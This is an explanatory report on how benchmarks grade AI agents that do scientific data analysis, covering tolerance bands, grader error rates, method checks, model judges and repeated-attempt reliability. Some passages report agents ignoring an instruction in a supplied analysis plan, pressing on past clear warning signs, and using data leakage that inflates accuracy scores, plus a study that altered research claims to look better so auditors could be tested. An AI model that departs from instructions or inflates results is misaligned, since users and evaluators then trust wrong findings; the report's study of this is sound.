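Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when its denominator is zero. In that case the grader passes sound and flawed answers equally often, so the score carries no information about p. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically generated graders, uses this denominator, expressed as a percentage, as its main measure of quality. A perfect grader gets 100, and a grader that passes everything or fails everything gets 0.

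The formula requires values for r and f, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correctness is already known. Estimates from a small sample are very uncertain. If the grader passes 10 of 50 answers known to be flawed, f is about 0.20, but a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.31. For the agent that scored 62 percent, the uncertainty in f alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 53 to 65 percent.

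### When the error rates are equal

If the grader has the same r and f for agents A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives

s_A − s_B = (1 − r − f) × (p_A − p_B)

With r = 0.10 and f = 0.20, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. The order is still correct, but a benchmark would need about twice as many tasks to tell the smaller gap from chance.

Changing the band's width moves r and f in opposite directions, so the scores can change a lot while the gap stays the same. The earlier example had four sound and four flawed analyses and a reference answer of 200. Suppose two agents are equally likely to produce any of the four sound values when they are right, and any of the four flawed values when they are wrong.

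| Band | r | f | Score of an agent right 60% of the time | Score of an agent right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 55% | 50% |
| 15% | 0 | 0.50 | 80% | 75% |

Depending on the tolerance band, the better agent scores anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, but it leads the other by 5 points with every band. The scores can therefore be used to compare the two agents, though neither score means much on its own.

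Wrong reference answers can shrink the gap in a similar way. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) considers a benchmark in which a fraction K of the items are faulty and two models do equally well on those items. The gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − K, and their order doesn't change. But a faulty item can also suit one model better than another. The stored answer to Sánchez's question, for example, included a detail that only some companies' models mentioned.

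### When the error rates differ

Suppose the band is wide enough to accept every sound answer, so r = 0. Agent A is right 60 percent of the time and has a false-pass rate of 0.10. Agent B is right 55 percent of the time and has a false-pass rate of 0.40. Their scores are

A: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64 percent

B: 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 73 percent

B leads by 9 points although A is right more often. The grader applies the same band to both agents, but they make different mistakes. A might use the wrong column or the wrong units, which produces a large error, while B leaves out small corrections. In this example, B overtakes A when B's false-pass rate exceeds 0.20.

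A band that is too narrow can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the grader rejects every flawed answer, but A often uses a sound method that differs from the one behind the reference answer. If A's false-fail rate is 0.20 and B's is zero, A scores 48 percent and B scores 55 percent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a reversal of this kind with model judges. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but one judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind and another's put it 11.5 behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For the first judge, 1 − r − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

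Correcting the scores with a single pair of error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the first judge's estimate of the gap was close to zero, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method that used labelled answers from each model put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points. The experiment used no tolerance bands, so it shows how a reversal happens but not how often bands cause one.

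Some checks on rankings can't detect a grader that is more lenient towards one model's mistakes. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, estimated its grader's error rates from 1,356 human labels, then recalculated the ranking 500 times with random grading errors added at those rates. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 kept the top two places every time, and only the closely matched models in places three to five moved. But the simulation used the same error rates for every model, varying them only by the type of criterion and the original verdict, so it tests only whether chance errors could change the order.

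### Halving and doubling the bands in the fly-behaviour pipeline

A tolerance sweep regrades the same answers at several widths, so it needs no new runs. The best evidence for scientific data analysis comes from Horstmann and colleagues. They ran four agents three times on each of the seven stages of their fly-behaviour pipeline, and two of the agents on the whole pipeline. They then regraded the work with the tolerances halved and doubled. The tolerance for tracking the flies' bodies was zero, so they moved that stage's threshold by 0.05 instead.

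Of 96 trials, 92 percent kept the same verdict when the bands doubled and 88 percent kept it when they halved. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that their main findings hold under reasonable changes in the thresholds.

Pass rates at most stages don't depend heavily on the width of the tolerance band, but they do at two. In feature computation, the agent turns the flies' tracks into measurements of behaviour. Ten of the 12 single-stage runs passed at the published width, and none passed at half that width. Claude Code and Codex each went from three passes to three failures. In gait segmentation, the agent labels when each leg is on the ground. Two of the 12 runs passed at the published width, and 8 passed when the width was doubled, including all three Codex runs.

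An agent can fail feature computation even if it gets most of the features right, because every feature must pass. For most features, the published band allows an average error of 1 percent of the feature's standard deviation. Halving the bands lowered Claude Code's average score across the features only from 1.86 to 1.76, where 1 is the pass mark and 2 is the maximum. A few borderline features were probably enough to make all three runs fail.

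The overall percentages look stable partly because some results were far from the threshold. For example, all 12 single-stage attempts at body tracking failed at every band width. The table shows each agent's total passes across the seven separate stages, out of 21 runs.

| Agent and model | Half width | Published width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
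| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Codex is three passes behind Claude Code at half width and one ahead at double width. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the sweep doesn't establish which agent is better. But the band's width does affect what a reader would conclude about individual stages. At the published width, agents can compute features reliably and only one of the four can segment gait at all. At half width, no agent can do either, and at double width, all four pass both stages at least once.

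### Exact and approximate grading in WirelessBench

*WirelessBench* poses engineering problems, such as calculating the capacity of a radio channel or allocating bandwidth to a moving user. Its results show how the band can favour one kind of system, but they are not evidence about scientific data analysis.

Its usual grader gives a number full credit if it is within 1 percent of the reference answer, 90 percent credit within 5 percent, and 70 percent credit within 10 percent. For comparison, its makers calculated scores under "exact" matching, which accepts an error of up to 0.1 percent.

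| System | Usual score | Exact-match score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system with tools | 84.64 | 79.05 | 5.59 |
| AFlow | 73.29 | 66.61 | 6.68 |
| GPT-4o, best of five by agreement | 69.46 | 53.14 | 16.32 |
| GPT-4o | 68.00 | 51.82 | 16.18 |
| ADAS | 62.32 | 52.07 | 10.25 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered without tools, and many of its numbers were close but not exact. The reference system ran its calculations in Python and checked its formulas and units, so stricter grading lowered its score much less. It leads GPT-4o by 16.6 points under the usual grader and 27.2 under exact matching. The estimated benefit of tools therefore depends heavily on how strict the grading is.

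The order also changes lower in the ranking. GPT-4o beats ADAS, a method for designing agents automatically, by 5.7 points under the usual grader but scores 0.25 points lower than ADAS under exact matching. The published ranks nonetheless put GPT-4o above ADAS under both graders.

This comparison covers only two settings, and the usual grader also gives partial credit. The reference system had other advantages, since the same team built both it and the benchmark, and it could look up the radio signal quality, which GPT-4o had to guess.

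Switching to a stricter grader can raise a model's score, which narrowing the band can't do. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded 24 models on 350 chemistry calculations with both a strict model judge and a program that allows approximate answers. Some models scored higher with the strict judge, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which got 41.8 percent from the judge and 38.3 percent from the program. The leader also changed, from o3 under the program to Grok-4 under the judge, though Grok-4 led by only 0.4 points. The two graders differ in more than width. For example, the program also compares the number of decimal places.

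### Twenty-one models at nine widths

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) has the most detailed of these sweeps, with 21 models and nine widths, six of which are in the table. Its subject is far from data analysis. It has no reference answers and tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.80 that a customer is asking for a refund and 0.25 that the customer is not. The two should add up to 1, so the model is off by 0.05, which is exactly the published tolerance and just passes.

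| Tolerance | Average score | Rank correlation with the published order | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 41.4 | 0.74 | 14 places |
| 0.03 | 66.0 | 0.98 | 3 places |
| 0.05 (published) | 71.7 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 79.6 | 0.95 | 4 places |
| 0.15 | 84.2 | 0.78 | 12 places |
| 0.2 | 87.2 | 0.60 | 15 places |

Widening the band from 0.03 to 0.1 raises the average score by almost 14 points but barely changes the ranking, and the same model stays first. At 0.2, the scores are closer together and the model that was seventh ranks first. A model called Verdict rises from 20th to fifth because two thirds of its errors are between 0.05 and 0.2 and so fall within the wider band.

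Very narrow bands distort the ranking in a different way. At a band of 0.001, a model called CLM rises 14 places. It scores each answer option independently, so it satisfies some of the rules exactly by design. Its higher rank reflects that design more than it reflects small errors.

### Why a stable sweep does not validate the band

Feng also graded a dummy model that ignores the text and gives every possible answer the same probability. It passes many of the tests automatically, since one half and one half always add up to 1. The dummy scored 89.4 at every tolerance up to 0.1 and 95.3 at 0.2, ranking above all 21 real models at every tolerance. Its failure was visible only in the separate accuracy score, which was 39.8 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

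The same thing can happen with a tolerance band around a reference answer. A score changes between two widths only if some answers have errors between those widths. A wrong method whose answers fall inside the narrowest band tested will pass at every width. For example, the distance correction that Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out of Nusrat's treatment calculations changes the answer by at most 6.5 percent. Someone who tested a 15 percent band by halving and doubling it would try 7.5, 15 and 30 percent, and the omission would pass at all three.

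Adding a 1 percent band would expose that mistake, but no band width would catch an agent that matches the reference without a sound analysis, for example by recalling a published value. Scores can also stay stable across a sweep because the reference answer is badly wrong, so sound analyses fail at every width tried.

The formula for the observed pass rate explains why the sweep can't settle the matter. A score of 80 percent at every width could come from an agent that is right 80 percent of the time and a grader that makes no errors. It could equally come from an agent that is right half the time and a grader that passes 60 percent of its flawed answers:

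0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80

To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which of the passing answers came from a sound analysis.

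## Can checking the method catch what the number misses?

Grading the work as well as the final number can sometimes show whether an agent reached a passing answer by a sound method. A program can inspect the agent's settings and files, or test whether its results, figure and conclusions agree. A person or a language model can read the agent's steps. These checks can catch errors that leave the answer inside the tolerance band, but they can also fail a sound analysis that the benchmark's makers did not expect.

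### Fixed rules for settings and files

In 30 of the 94 CompMat-Bench tasks, the agent only prepares the input files for a materials simulation that would take too long to run during a test. Zhang and colleagues grade these files with a program that works out the value each setting would take, including the software's defaults. The agent can therefore leave out a setting when the default is correct.

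Apart from 14 that concern ordering, protocol or syntax, the benchmark's 1,191 checks are of four kinds.

| Kind of check | Number | What passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 696 | A value inside a band, or beyond a limit | A resolution setting above a minimum |
| Physical equivalence | 192 | Anything physically the same as the reference | A crystal structure with every atom shifted by the same amount |
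| Subset | 184 | A file that contains a decisive setting, or lacks a forbidden one | Electron spin switched on for a magnetic material |
| Exact match | 105 | The reference answer only | A count, a sign or a category |

Zhang and colleagues list mistakes that several of four agents had in common. In one task, the agents had to provide the inputs to simulate two stacked, atom-thin layers. Weak attractions called van der Waals forces hold the layers together, and the user has to add a correction for them. All four agents left it out. In another task, three agents described a magnetic crystal in a way that would build only one of its groups of chromium atoms.

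A simulation with either mistake could finish normally and return a number. A rule about the setting rejects the mistake no matter how little it would change that number, so it can catch small omissions like the missing polarity correction in Nusrat's beam calibrations, which never moved the result outside the tolerance band.

Agents also did worse on these input-preparation tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the team's own agent software, passed 77 percent of them and 97 percent of the others. The lower pass rate partly reflects a lack of feedback, because running the software would have revealed some of the mistakes. In one task, a line in an input file needed six element names, one for each type of atom, but all four agents wrote two, as in the manual's example. The task asked only for the input files, so the agents didn't run the simulation and saw no error message.

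Zhang and colleagues also chain related tasks into workflows, in which the agent runs every simulation itself. They grade only the final quantities of these workflows, so a wrong setting can pass if its effect is small enough. Fifteen runs of the chromium nitride workflow failed, and nine of these had used unsuitable settings in a step that represents the electrons as localised clouds. Each time, the software's output contained a clear sign of trouble, either clouds four to eight times as large as in the passing runs or a calculation that had not converged. The agents continued anyway, and the magnetic couplings they calculated were wrong by up to 116 percent. Grading the final numbers was enough to fail these runs, but checking the size of the clouds would also have shown why they failed.

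### An 18 percent increase with the wrong interval

An agent's outputs can also contradict each other. *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from figures in 27 published articles. The agent submits a program, a file of numerical results, a figure and a list of separate claims. The grader reruns the program, records which data it reads and which numbers it plots, and checks the links from the data to each claim.

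One task asks how extreme heat affects the number of orders that food-delivery workers complete. In the hottest weather, above 40 °C, they completed 18.0 percent more orders at lunchtime than at 20 °C, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.6 to 23.6 percent. The supplied files store these values on a logarithmic scale. To turn a stored value x into a percentage change, the agent has to calculate

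100 × (e^x − 1)

for the estimate and for both ends of the interval. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that converts only the estimate.

| | Stored value | Correct percentage | Value in the faulty results file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.166 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Lower end of interval | 0.119 | 12.6 | 0.119 |
| Upper end of interval | 0.212 | 23.6 | 0.212 |

The agent's written conclusion could still give the correct increase and interval. But its results file and figure would contain an interval from 0.119 to 0.212, which does not include 18.0. A grader that checked only the estimate or the written conclusion would pass this work.

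A more consistent mistake would be harder to detect. If an agent multiplied all three stored values by 100 without taking the exponential, it would report an increase of 16.6 percent with an interval from 11.9 to 21.2. The estimate lies inside the interval, and the figure and conclusion could agree with both. All three numbers are within 15 percent of the correct ones. Comparing the agent's outputs with each other would not expose this mistake, so the grader needs to recalculate the results from the data, as Liu and colleagues' grader does.

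Their scoring also prevents a good conclusion from making up for a bad calculation. Each claim needs one path of evidence through the calculations and another through the figure, and a path scores only as much as its weakest part:

path score = lowest score of any part of the path

claim score = lowest of (best calculation path, best figure path, accuracy of the claim)

If four parts of a path score 1, 1, 0.4 and 1, the path scores 0.4 rather than their average of 0.85. An automated text matcher tests whether differently worded claims mean the same thing, but a match cannot override a failed numerical check.

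### Did agreement mean the results were right?

Liu and colleagues found that agents' claims matched the agents' own results almost as often when those results were wrong (91.0 percent of the time) as when they were right (91.8 percent). They ran ten combinations of agent and model on all 100 tasks, and 718 of the 1,000 submissions executed successfully.

About 51 percent of the submissions that executed had correct results. The share was also about 51 percent among those whose claims matched their results, so checking for this match is almost no help in identifying correct results.

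Agreement between the results and the figure is slightly more useful. The two matched in 97.3 percent of submissions with correct results and 82.2 percent of those with wrong ones, so a match raises the chance that the results are correct only from 51 to about 55 percent. A mismatch is a much stronger signal, because only about 13 percent of submissions with a mismatch had correct results.

Most errors came too early for these comparisons to detect. Among the 936 submissions that lacked a complete chain of evidence, 48 percent first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed the data. An agent that has chosen the wrong rows can still calculate, plot and describe the result consistently. Another 30 percent failed to run or did not supply the required files.

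### Silent mistakes in a study of eye disease

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of patients treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers had released their data and code, so Wu and colleagues could compare the agent's numbers and method with theirs. The agent wrote its own analysis plan in nine runs and was given one in nine others. Seventeen of the 18 runs produced results.

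One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. Seven of the nine runs without a supplied plan analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the error to a strict inequality, which excludes cases that fall exactly on a boundary. The 184 missing eyes are 3 percent of the total, so the incorrect count would pass with a 15 percent tolerance band. The median time also hardly changed, at 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without the missing eyes.

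The agent also had to estimate how initial eyesight affected this outcome. The reference answer is a hazard ratio of 1.434, which means that eyes with an initial score five letters higher reached the 70-letter mark at a 43 percent higher rate. The supplied plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of this model, along with the reason. All eight completed runs that received the plan included the number of injections anyway.

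The table shows how a 15 percent band would treat the hazard ratios from the 16 runs that reported one.

| Reported hazard ratio | Runs | What the agent did | Result with a 15% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.427 to 1.436 | 6 | Came close to the reference, although four of the runs included the injection count against the plan | Pass |
| 1.219 to 1.329 | 5 | Included the injection count, which biased the estimate | Pass |
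| 1.075 | 5 | Reported the effect of one letter instead of five | Fail |

The lowest biased value, 1.219, is 14.99 percent below the reference and barely passes. It implies that the rate rises 22 percent for every five letters, about half the increase in the reference analysis. A 5 percent band would reject all five biased estimates, but it would still pass the four runs that ignored the plan and got almost the right number. No practical band could catch those four, so someone has to read the model formula in the code.

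The band would also fail five answers that are correct on another scale, because 1.075 to the fifth power is about 1.44. All five runs had also dropped the 184 eyes, though, so their work was not wholly sound.

In another run, the agent wrote its own Python code and divided the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, producing a table with 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This error inflated the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867. For a different outcome, the same run reversed the direction of an effect, and the agent called the result a paradox without questioning it. A simple check on the number of rows would have flagged the run.

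In one of its two best plans, the agent excluded the injection count, but it then included the count in its code. A grader that reads only the agent's description of its method would miss this mistake.

### When a mistake improves the score

Some mistakes make an analysis look better. One such mistake in predictive modelling is data leakage, which means using information that would not be available at the time of the prediction. For example, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital could use a diagnosis that doctors recorded later in the stay.

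*LeakBench* (2026) tests agents that build clinical prediction models and scores their accuracy by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The agents that failed the leakage audit had the highest apparent scores. In one comparison on data from several hospitals, the apparent score was 0.28 and the score without leakage was 0.14. Some runs had no explicit instruction to avoid leakage, so they show that rewarding accuracy can encourage leakage, not that agents knowingly broke a rule.

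SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because it consists of two AI-written summaries of a study of 220 data-science tasks. According to both, most of the agents' solutions contained at least one methodological failure, and leakage could coincide with higher accuracy. Neither gives a rate.

A two-sided tolerance band can catch leakage if the reference answer comes from a model without leakage. A 15 percent band around a reference score of 0.14 runs from 0.119 to 0.161, so a leaking model that scores 0.28 fails. But graders of predictive models often set only a minimum score, so that more accurate models don't fail. With a minimum of 0.119, the leaking model would pass.

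### Can a model judge find the mistake?

Reading the agent's work can reveal faults that don't show up in the final number. ReplicationBench's human readers, for example, found invented values. A model judge could do this reading more cheaply, but in tests with planted errors, judges miss many of them.

*Tampered ML* (2026) showed models pairs of machine-learning experiments, one with the original design and one with a planted flaw such as data leakage. Each model judged all 1,858 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time.

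| Model | Correct, averaged over both orders | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 86–88% | 78–79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 66% | 43% |

The difference between the columns shows how often the order decided the verdict. Opus 4.6 chose the same position in both orders on about 46 percent of the pairs, so it was right in only one of them. The two stronger models did this on about 17 percent. Grading an agent is also harder in one respect, because the judge usually has no flawless version of the same analysis for comparison.

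A judge with a full record of the agent's steps can still miss false claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 research claims from each of three AI research systems and altered 25 in each set to make the results look better. Coding agents then audited the claims against the records. Even those running GPT-5.6 Sol missed some of the false claims. The auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of the other two systems, which suggests that a record has to make the relevant evidence easy to find. However, DiscoveryAgent's own developers ran this comparison.

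Some errors leave no sign in the record, so *AdaPRA* (2026) uses a supervising agent that runs its own checks on the code and output files. In the eye study, for example, the code ran without an error, but counting the table's rows would have shown that there were too many.

Checks like these find only some silent errors, even when the agent has a chance to respond to them. *Fail Loudly* (2026) compares DS-STAR, an agent that already verifies its work repeatedly, with RADAR, a system that challenges suspect choices during the analysis. Across 1,054 tasks, RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 to 289, which is still more than a quarter of the tasks. RADAR also changes how the agent explores the data, so its checks may not account for the whole improvement.

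Judges are even less reliable when they have to identify the step that went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gave judges 57 agent runs, 47 of which had failed. GPT-5.5 and o3, the pair that agreed most often, marked the same step in 21 runs, and all three main judges did so in only three runs.

Two human annotators also had trouble. They gave the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs, and one found no mistake in 11 of the runs while the other found none in 7. A pass from one careful reader, human or model, therefore does not prove that an analysis is sound. When readers disagree about what went wrong, the run still failed, but it is risky to award or deduct points for a particular step.

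### A 3 percent rule that would fail exact answers

The instructions to a judge can also be wrong. Qiao and colleagues meant their judge to accept answers within 3 percent of the reference, but in their prompt they told it to compare the threshold with the ratio of the two answers instead of their relative difference. If the reference and the agent's answer are both 200, the ratio is 1, far above 0.03, so the exact answer would fail. Two positive answers would pass only if one were at least 33 times the other.

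The judge probably did not follow this rule literally, because the trained agent scored 68 percent on tests with the same judge. It may have applied the rule Qiao and colleagues intended. In that case, the written rule doesn't describe how the judge graded, and a reader can't be sure that it applied a 3 percent band consistently. A program with the same mistake would have failed every exact answer, and someone would probably have noticed at once.

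A benchmark can avoid this problem by having a program do the arithmetic and the judge decide questions of meaning. The program's formula may still be wrong, but a few answers with known verdicts are enough to test it.

### Sound work that fails a method check

Every extra check is another chance to fail good work. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound submissions, independently of the others, and a submission must pass them all. With 12 checks, the typical number in CompMat-Bench, the share of sound submissions that fail is

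1 − 0.99¹² = 11 percent

With 55 checks, the most in any of its tasks, the share is 42 percent. Real checks often depend on the same choice, so the actual share may be lower. Zhang and colleagues found several correct answers that their rules had rejected. They corrected those rules but warn that similar faults may remain.

A bad step also does not always lead to a bad report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when the evidence for an analysis is invalid. Experts read reports from 32 cases in which the agent did not hold back. Seventeen reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence had ruled out. The other 15 either withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A grader that looked only at the steps would fail all 32, which is reasonable if the benchmark tests discipline during the analysis but too strict if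 it tests whether the final report is safe to use.

The experts also reviewed the benchmark's decisions about whether an agent should go ahead or hold back. They agreed with 39 of the 40 decisions to hold back, but with only 16 of the 20 to go ahead. Experts can therefore disagree about whether a step is valid, just as sound analysts can disagree about the final number.

A reference method can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that the published eye-disease analysis violated an assumption of its statistical model and did not account for measurements that came from the same patient. The agents repeated these faults. An agent that fixed them could have gotten a different number and failed both the numerical comparison and a comparison with the original code.

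Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying several acceptable methods and ways of drawing the figure before testing. If an agent uses a method that is not on the list, an expert reviews it. If the expert accepts the method, the team adds it to the rules and scores the submission again. Sound work that the team didn't expect can then get credit, but the process takes more expert time.

The expert work needed to check methods limits how many tasks a benchmark can include. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tests whether agents can reuse published neuroscience data. Many of the failures it describes occurred in working code and were hard to see in overall scores. To find them, a scientist who knew the field had to study each paper, write a reference solution and document it in detail. The same documentation made it practical to use a model as the judge for later runs, so model grading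 also depended on the experts' work.

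## What does a pass rate say about reliability?

People use a single pass rate to support three claims about an agent: that it can do a task, that it does the task correctly every time, and that its result needs no checking. One success is some evidence that the agent can do the task, but finding out whether it succeeds every time requires repeated attempts. Even if an agent always passes, its results may still need checking, because the grader may be accepting the same wrong analysis each time.

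### Three ways to count repeated attempts

When an agent attempts every task k times, researchers can report three numbers:

- **Average pass rate**, or pass@1: the share of all attempts that pass.
- **Success at least once**, or pass@k: the share of tasks with at least one passing attempt.
- **Success every time**, or pass^k: the share of tasks on which all k attempts pass.

Suppose an agent passes each attempt at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent. Then

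chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of k passes = p^k

If an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent attempts, it is almost certain to pass at least once, but it has only a 59 percent chance of passing all five.

An agent that averages 90 percent across a whole benchmark can do better than that, because some tasks may be easier for it than others. The three agents below have the same average.

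| Chance of passing each attempt | Average | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Real agents usually fall between the extremes, because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Each attempt starts fresh but uses the same model, question and data. A model that misunderstands a column heading once will probably misunderstand it again. A wrong reference answer also causes every sound attempt to fail.

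The fly-behaviour study shows how strong this tendency can be. Horstmann and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at each task, and in 73 percent of the pairings of agent and task, all three attempts got the same verdict. About 57 percent of the single-stage attempts passed. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the three verdicts would have agreed only about a quarter of the time:

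0.57³ + 0.43³ = 0.26

Measuring whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts is useful when someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as with a proof that a computer can check. Data analysis often has no such check, and the measure also rewards guessing. If each guess has a 13 percent chance of landing inside the tolerance band, an agent that makes five independent guesses has about a 50 percent chance of passing at least once, but only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of passing all five times.

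Five passes in a row are still weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a given task. An agent that passes 55 percent of attempts would get five in a row about 5 percent of the time. An evaluator would need 59 passes in a row to rule out a pass rate below 95 percent with the same confidence.

### Hard questions that Claude could not solve twice

Anthropic gave each question in BioMysteryBench, its set of 99 bioinformatics problems, to up to five human experts. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. Each Claude model attempted every question five times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4 percent on the questions that experts had solved and 23.5 percent on the other 23. When Anthropic published the results in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had the highest score on those 23, at 30 percent.

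Anthropic also let Mythos Preview analyse the results. It took the questions each model had solved at least once and counted how often the model had solved them.

| Model and question set | Solved 4 or 5 times | Solved 1 or 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, solved by experts | 86% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6, not solved by experts | 44% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6, solved by experts | 75% | 9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, not solved by experts | 22% | 56% |

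On the harder questions, Opus 4.6 was as likely to have solved a question only once or twice as to have solved it reliably. Mythos Preview did better on the questions that experts had solved, where 94 percent of its successes were reliable, but its successes were also less consistent on the harder questions.

The percentages for the harder set come from very few questions. Opus 4.6 passed 27 of its 115 attempts there, and the published shares fit only if those passes came from nine questions. It solved four of them at least four times, one three times, and four once or twice. A different result on one question would move a share by about 11 percentage points.

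Mythos Preview attributed the rare successes to lucky lines of reasoning. Some could also be lucky guesses, since many answers are categories, such as the organ a sample came from. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly has a 67 percent chance of being right at least once in five attempts. In either case, a researcher without the answer key would have several conflicting answers and no easy way to tell which was right.

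The comparison with humans also mixes two of the measures. A question counts as solvable by humans if any one of up to five experts solved it, while Claude's score is an average over attempts. The other 23 questions are by definition the ones no expert solved, so Claude's 30 percent on them doesn't show that it is generally more reliable than an expert.

### Five correct answers out of five

A benchmark can require consistency. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, on subjects from river levels to government budgets. Agents can run code and fetch web pages. Each of 26 models attempted every question five times, and the main score counts only the questions a model got right all five times.

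The grader first checks whether the agent's number is equivalent to the reference answer, and it also uses a model judge. The announcement doesn't specify how close the number has to be to count as equivalent.

The table compares the main score with what that score would be if every question were equally hard for the model and the attempts were independent.

| Model | Average pass rate | All five, if questions were equally hard | All five, observed |
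|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 13% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 11% | 41% |

All three models are far more consistent than they would be if their attempts at each question were independent, but some are more consistent than others. Opus 5 and Gemini have the same average, yet Opus 5 scores 13 points higher on the stricter measure. Gemini solved 81 percent of the questions at least once and 41 percent every time. On the 40 percent it solved only sometimes, it was right a little more than half the time.

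GPT-5.5 has the highest average but comes second on the main score. The gap between it and Opus 5 is three questions out of 80, which is too small to show which model is more reliable.

Requiring an agent to pass all five attempts at a task also makes the width of the tolerance band matter more. Suppose random variation pushes 5 percent of sound answers outside a narrow band. An agent that always analyses the data correctly would then pass 95 percent of attempts on average, but it would pass all five on only 77 percent of tasks if the variation were independent across attempts.

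A wide tolerance band can hide variation in an agent's answers. With a reference answer of 200 and a 15 percent band, an agent that reports 172, 185, 200, 214 and 228 passes every time, although its largest answer is a third higher than its smallest. To find out whether an agent's answers agree, an evaluator has to compare the numbers as well as the pass/fail results.

### Taking points off for instability

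*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła et al., 2026) combines accuracy and consistency in one score. Its agents analyse records from a simulated supply chain in which some suppliers deliver poor goods. Each agent must use later orders and sales to identify which combinations of supplier and product caused the problems. The agent's score, from 0 to 1, is the overlap between its list and the true one.

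The researchers tested 15 configurations, most of them a model at a low or high reasoning effort, with five runs in each of four versions of the task. They measured instability with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and then calculated

utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

Across all configurations, the mean score was 0.36 and the mean utility, which discounts scores for variation, was 0.15. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, had a mean score of 0.87 and a utility of 0.70. GPT-5.2 had a higher mean score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.65 versus 0.50) but a lower utility (0.28 versus 0.35) because its scores varied more.

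The size of this discount is a matter of choice. Łabędzki and colleagues took the constants 2.25 and 0.88 from research on how people weigh losses. There is no particular reason these constants should describe the harm done by an unstable analysis.

The formula also doesn't penalize an agent for making the same errors in every run. An agent that always found the same half of the faulty combinations would keep its full score of 0.50 and rank second. In an extreme case, the published averages for GPT-5.4 mini at low effort imply that it scored zero in 19 of 20 runs. Because the formula counts five zeros in a row as perfectly stable, the model's average stability factor was 0.75, almost the same as the winner's 0.77.

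### From single stages to a whole pipeline

An agent can be reliable on separate tasks but unreliable on a project that combines them. If an agent has an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of seven stages, it has only a 48 percent chance of passing all seven. In the fly-behaviour study, multiplying the pass rates for separate stages predicts no complete successes, because neither of the two agents that attempted the whole pipeline ever passed body tracking or gait segmentation as a separate task. But these agents also did worse inside the pipeline on stages they could usually pass separately.

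The agents had the instructions for every stage in six of the 12 failed attempts at the whole pipeline. Horstmann and colleagues could grade three of the earlier stages without relying on the output of the stages before them. The table compares the results for these three stages and the final stage with the results of the same agents' single-stage attempts. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.4.

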